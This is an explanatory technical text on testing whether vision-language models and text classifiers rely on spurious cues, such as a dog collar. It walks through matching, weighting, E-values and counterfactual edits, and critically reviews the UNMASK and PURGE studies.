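*Matching* pairs each photograph with a similar one from the other group and drops the rest. This dataset has enough photographs for 150 pairs of large dogs and 100 pairs of small ones. If the selected photographs are typical, accuracy in the pairs is 94.0% with a collar and 86.8% without, so the gap falls from 17.6 points to 7.2. ICON² used the same idea when it compared cars of equal size.

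*Weighting* keeps every photograph but counts some more than others. To give the dogs without collars the same size mix as the dogs with collars, each photograph without a collar gets the weight

w = P(size | collar) / P(size | no collar)

The weight is 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 for large dogs and 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 for small ones. The weighted accuracy without a collar is 92.4%, and the gap is 3.6 points. There is no gap for large dogs and an 18-point gap for small ones, so the adjusted gap depends on the size mix, as in the earlier example. The mix is 80% large dogs here and 60% in the matched pairs.

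Weighting also has a cost in precision. The effective number of photographs is

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

The 500 photographs without a collar therefore give about as much precision as 228 equally weighted ones.

Neither method guarantees a fair comparison. "Small" is a broad category, and the small dogs without visible collars may be smaller than the small dogs with them. Narrower categories would help, but each would contain few photographs. Three levels each of size, blur, occlusion and viewpoint give 81 combinations, with only about six photographs per combination in each group on average. Some combinations will have photographs in only one group, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

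A *propensity score* reduces this problem by combining all the measured factors into one number, here the estimated probability that a photograph shows a collar. The developer then matches photographs with similar scores. Missing data can still be a problem. *Association of Periprocedural GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Therapy*, a medical study using this method, left out patients with missing data on the matching factors. If a photograph collection lacks outlines mainly for half-hidden dogs, leaving those dogs out would remove the cases that matter most.

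The developer should also avoid matching on anything the collar may change, such as the model's confidence that it sees a dog. Matching on such things would hide part of the reliance on the collar that the developer is trying to measure.

The comparison shows that size accounts for much of the gap, but differences in blur or viewpoint may explain some of the rest. The gap could therefore still come from harder pictures, faulty labels or either kind of reliance.

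### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Matching can't be relied on to balance a factor that nobody has measured, but we can calculate how strong that factor would have to be. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced for this purpose:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, the higher of two rates divided by the lower. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked strongly enough to both the cue and the outcome. The E-value is the minimum strength needed when the two links are equally strong. The table gives E-values calculated from Qwen2-VL's average accuracies on COCO.

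| | With the cue | Without the cue | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | 4.7% | 19.9% | 4.23 | 7.9 |
| **Successes** | 95.3% | 80.1% | 1.19 | 1.7 |

If we count failures, a factor such as blur would have to be 7.9 times as common without the cue and make a miss 7.9 times as likely to explain the accuracy gap. If we count successes, sharpness would have to be 1.7 times as common with the cue and make a success 1.7 times as likely. Both requirements come from the same data, even though the first sounds almost impossible to meet and the second sounds easy.

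To see where the formula comes from, suppose a hidden factor is a times as common in one group as in the other and makes the outcome b times as likely. The largest risk ratio it can produce by itself is

ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b both to E and the result to RR gives the formula for the E-value. If one link is weaker than E, the other can make up for it by being stronger than E.

In the earlier example, target size alone produced a 15.1-point gap. On the scale of misses, small targets were 6.4 times as common without the cue (64% against 10%), and the model missed them 15 times as often as large ones (30% against 2%). On the scale of successes, large targets were 2.5 times as common with the cue (90% against 36%), and the model found them 1.4 times as often as small ones (98% against 70%). Target size is strong enough to explain the gap on both scales, although its links to the cue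 and to accuracy look far weaker on the second.

The scales differ because a ratio depends on the size of the numbers as well as the difference between them. The difference is 15.2 points either way, which is large compared with a 4.7% failure rate but small compared with an 80.1% success rate. Success also can't exceed 100%, so even if Qwen2-VL found every target with the cue present, the E-value for successes would be only 1.8. *Combined use of Donepezil and Memantine increases the probability of five-year survival* also counts successes (surviving patients), and its risk ratio of 1.085 gives an E-value of only 1.39.

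A high E-value for failures can be just as misleading. On HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL was 99.3% accurate with the cue and 93.4% accurate without it, which gives an E-value of about 18. But random rankings produced an accuracy gap almost as large. The E-value treats the observed association as real, so it doesn't account for chance or for picking the strongest cue.

With percentage points, there is no need to choose between successes and failures. By the earlier formula, target size would produce a gap of about 15 points if the share of small targets differed by about 39 points between the groups and accuracy differed by about 39 points between small and large targets (0.39 × 0.39 = 0.152). If one difference were smaller, the other would have to be larger. A developer can compare these numbers with measurements from real photographs.

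For the small dogs, the failure rates are 12% and 30%, which give a risk ratio of 2.5 and an E-value of 4.4. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* recommends paying more attention to the confidence limit closest to no effect. Here that limit is about 1.44, with an E-value of 2.2. If blur were 2.2 times as common among the small dogs without collars and made misses 2.2 times as likely, the collar might have no effect. That seems quite possible, so harder pictures could still explain the remaining gap.

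Another way to look for hidden factors is to repeat the analysis with a cue that shouldn't matter. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* studies shingles vaccination and dementia, and repeats the analysis with flu vaccination to check for leftover confounding. For dogs, the developer could sort the photographs by whether a shirt button is visible. If the gap for buttons were about as large as the gap for collars, sharp, close photographs would be a likely explanation for both. The comparison is imperfect because a visible button usually means a person is nearby, which may also be a cue.

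### Removing and inserting the collar

The developer collects 300 more photographs of small dogs with collars, and the model finds 264 of the dogs (88%). The developer makes two edited copies of each photograph, one without the collar and one without a strip of fur of the same size. The second copy is a control for editing artefacts. The model finds 258 dogs after the fur edit (86%) and 237 after the collar edit (79%).

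The model's accuracy is 7 points lower when the collar is removed than when a strip of fur is removed. The model finds 25 dogs only in the copy without the strip of fur and 4 only in the copy without the collar. If the two edits had the same effect, a split this uneven would happen about once in 10,000 tries. Both copies show the same dog with the same label, so faulty labels and differences between photographs can't explain the result. If the collar edit did no extra damage to the dog, the model relies on the collar.

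But 7 points is less than half of the 18-point gap for small dogs. The other 11 points may come from blur, faulty labels or another cue, such as a lead. To measure the effect of faulty labels, people could cover the collar in every photograph in the comparison, including those the model got right, and then check the labels.

The developer then takes 300 photographs of cats and other small animals and makes two copies of each, one with a dog collar and one with a plain ribbon around the neck. The model reports a dog in 6 of the copies with a ribbon (2%) and 27 of the copies with a collar (9%). The collar adds 7 percentage points to the hallucination rate. People would have to check that the image editor hadn't also made the animals look more like dogs.

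The collar helps the model find dogs but also makes it report dogs that aren't there. If the share of dogs among pictures with a collar is q, the expected change in errors per 100 such pictures is

7 × (1 − q) − 7 × q

In one home, 90% of the pictures with a collar show a dog, so the collar prevents 5.6 errors per 100 pictures. In a boarding house for cats, only 5% of the pictures with a collar show a dog, so the collar adds 6.3 errors per 100 pictures. This calculation assumes that the animals in both places are as hard to see as those in the tests. The developer should check the calculation against real photographs from the boarding house.

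Relying on the collar is useful in the home and harmful in the boarding house. Whether the collar is "spurious" in the home still depends on the definition. The results also don't show how well a model would do if it had never learned to associate collars with dogs. Such a model might find more of the dogs without collars.

### A similar sequence for text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) followed a similar sequence with text classifiers. They say SpurLens measures correlation rather than a cue's causal contribution. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

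GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each with a short program to check for it, for instance by looking for "never" or "no" in the second sentence. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172 patterns. The team tested which ones were associated with a label, repeated the test on data they had set aside, and kept ten based on how strong the association was, how common the pattern was and how well it predicted the label.

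They then screened the models for signs of reliance, using examples where the pattern was present but its usual label was wrong. For all ten patterns, both models chose that label more often than when the pattern was absent. This increase is similar to a hallucination gap and could also come from other differences between the examples.

GPT-4o rewrote the sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. A program verified that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. A pattern passed if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average (p < 0.01). Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs. The data and patterns were the same for both models, so associations in the data couldn't have revealed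 this difference.

The pattern that failed the test for both models had the strongest association with its label, with an odds ratio of 10. But the test used only 27 pairs of original and edited examples, and its statistical power was 0.34, so it would miss an effect of the observed size about two times in three. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by an average of 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed. We therefore can't conclude that the models ignore this pattern.

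In an audit of 50 edited sentence pairs, a reviewer counted five that failed to preserve the label, including some where the edit softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". In such cases, a change in the classifier's answer may be correct. GPT-4o also removed several patterns together when they appeared in the same example, which can exaggerate the effect of each one.

In a separate test on film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns passed, although words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the opinion that the classifier is meant to detect. The edits also had to preserve that opinion, so the result shows only that BERT didn't depend on particular words. It may still have relied on opinion words in general.

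### What a wrong verdict could cost

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, which trains models to stop associating objects with their surroundings. One version, PURGE-M, finds cues with the SpurLens procedure but uses nine GPT-4 proposals per object instead of 32. Nobody selects the cues by hand afterwards, so an unsuitable cue such as "vegetable" for a carrot could be included.

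The training uses about 8,000 photographs of targets without their cues and 8,000 of cues without their targets. In the most successful variant, it minimises the average of

−log P(yes | target, no cue) + (2λ/β) × log(1 + [P(yes | cue, no target) / P₀(yes | cue, no target)]^β)

P is the model's current probability and P₀ is its probability before this training. The first term rewards "yes" when the target is present without the cue, and the second penalises "yes" when only the cue is present. λ sets the strength of the penalty and β sets its shape.

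The cost of a wrong verdict depends on what really caused the gap:

- If the missed dogs are too small, unlearning collars won't make them larger, and the developer may overlook a better fix, such as a higher resolution.
- If the collar is useful, a model that ignores it loses the benefit. In the hypothetical home, this could mean up to 5.6 more errors per 100 pictures with a collar.
- If some photographs labelled as having no dog actually contain one, the training teaches the model to deny a visible dog. When the PURGE team checked 5,000 photographs that should have shown a cue without its target, another object detector failed to confirm this for 7.8% of them. Some of these may be detector errors.

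The team also measured how many of LLaVA-1.6's correct answers became wrong after the training. On 4,000 questions from POPE, which asks whether objects are present in photographs, 12 correct answers became wrong and 940 wrong answers became right, raising accuracy from 72.4% to 95.6%. On two other benchmarks, correct answers became wrong for 0.35% and 0.75% of the questions. These results show no large loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. However, most of the newly wrong answers involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous targets, for which the surroundings are most likely to be useful, so a low overall rate could hide a higher one on such pictures.

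Average accuracy did fall in one comparison, which used the Waterbirds dataset and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 93.5%, but only 54.4% for the worst combination of bird and background. PURGE-M raised the worst result to 79.6% and lowered the average to 90.9%. Many developers would accept this trade, but it would be a bad one if they used the model where the unusual combinations never occurred.

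It is less clear that PURGE-M reduced reliance on the cues. The team reported accuracy separately for photographs from COCO's training set with and without the target and the cue. The table shows the gaps calculated from these results, in percentage points, before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8 / 6 | 13 / 11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 / 7 | 12 / 12 |
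| Qwen3.5 | −1 / −3 | 11 / 10 |

Accuracy rose in all four groups for every model, but the gaps barely changed. This looks more like a general improvement at answering the questions than the removal of a particular cue. Qwen3.5 didn't even have a positive accuracy gap before the training.

The original models also did surprisingly badly. LLaVA-1.6 reported the target in 55% of the photographs that contained neither the target nor the cue, while Hosseini and colleagues found a rate of 2.7% for LLaVA-v1.6 in their COCO photographs without the cue. The photographs differed, but the difference in rates is very large. The way the PURGE team asked the questions or read the answers may have made the original model look worse. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning the format. The main results also come from single training runs, although a smaller experiment with three runs gave stable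 scores.

### When the gap alone is enough

A developer who wants to find a model's mistakes can use the gap without knowing its cause. At Qwen2-VL's average rates on COCO, 100 pictures without the cue contain about 20 misses, compared with about 5 in 100 pictures with it. A developer with time to inspect 100 pictures would do better to start with those without the cue, and would lose only a little time if the gap were due to chance.

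The gap can also justify collecting more test pictures without the cue or asking a person to check the model's answers on such pictures. If a shelter wants to find stray dogs and the model misses a fifth of the dogs without collars in similar photographs, the shelter needs to know this whatever the cause. It should confirm the rate on new photographs with reliable labels before acting on it.

Before retraining the model to ignore collars, the developer needs evidence that it relies on them and that this reliance causes harm where people use the model. Looking at the dogs the model missed is an easy way to decide what to test first. If most of them are only a few pixels wide, the developer should try a higher resolution before retraining the model to ignore collars.
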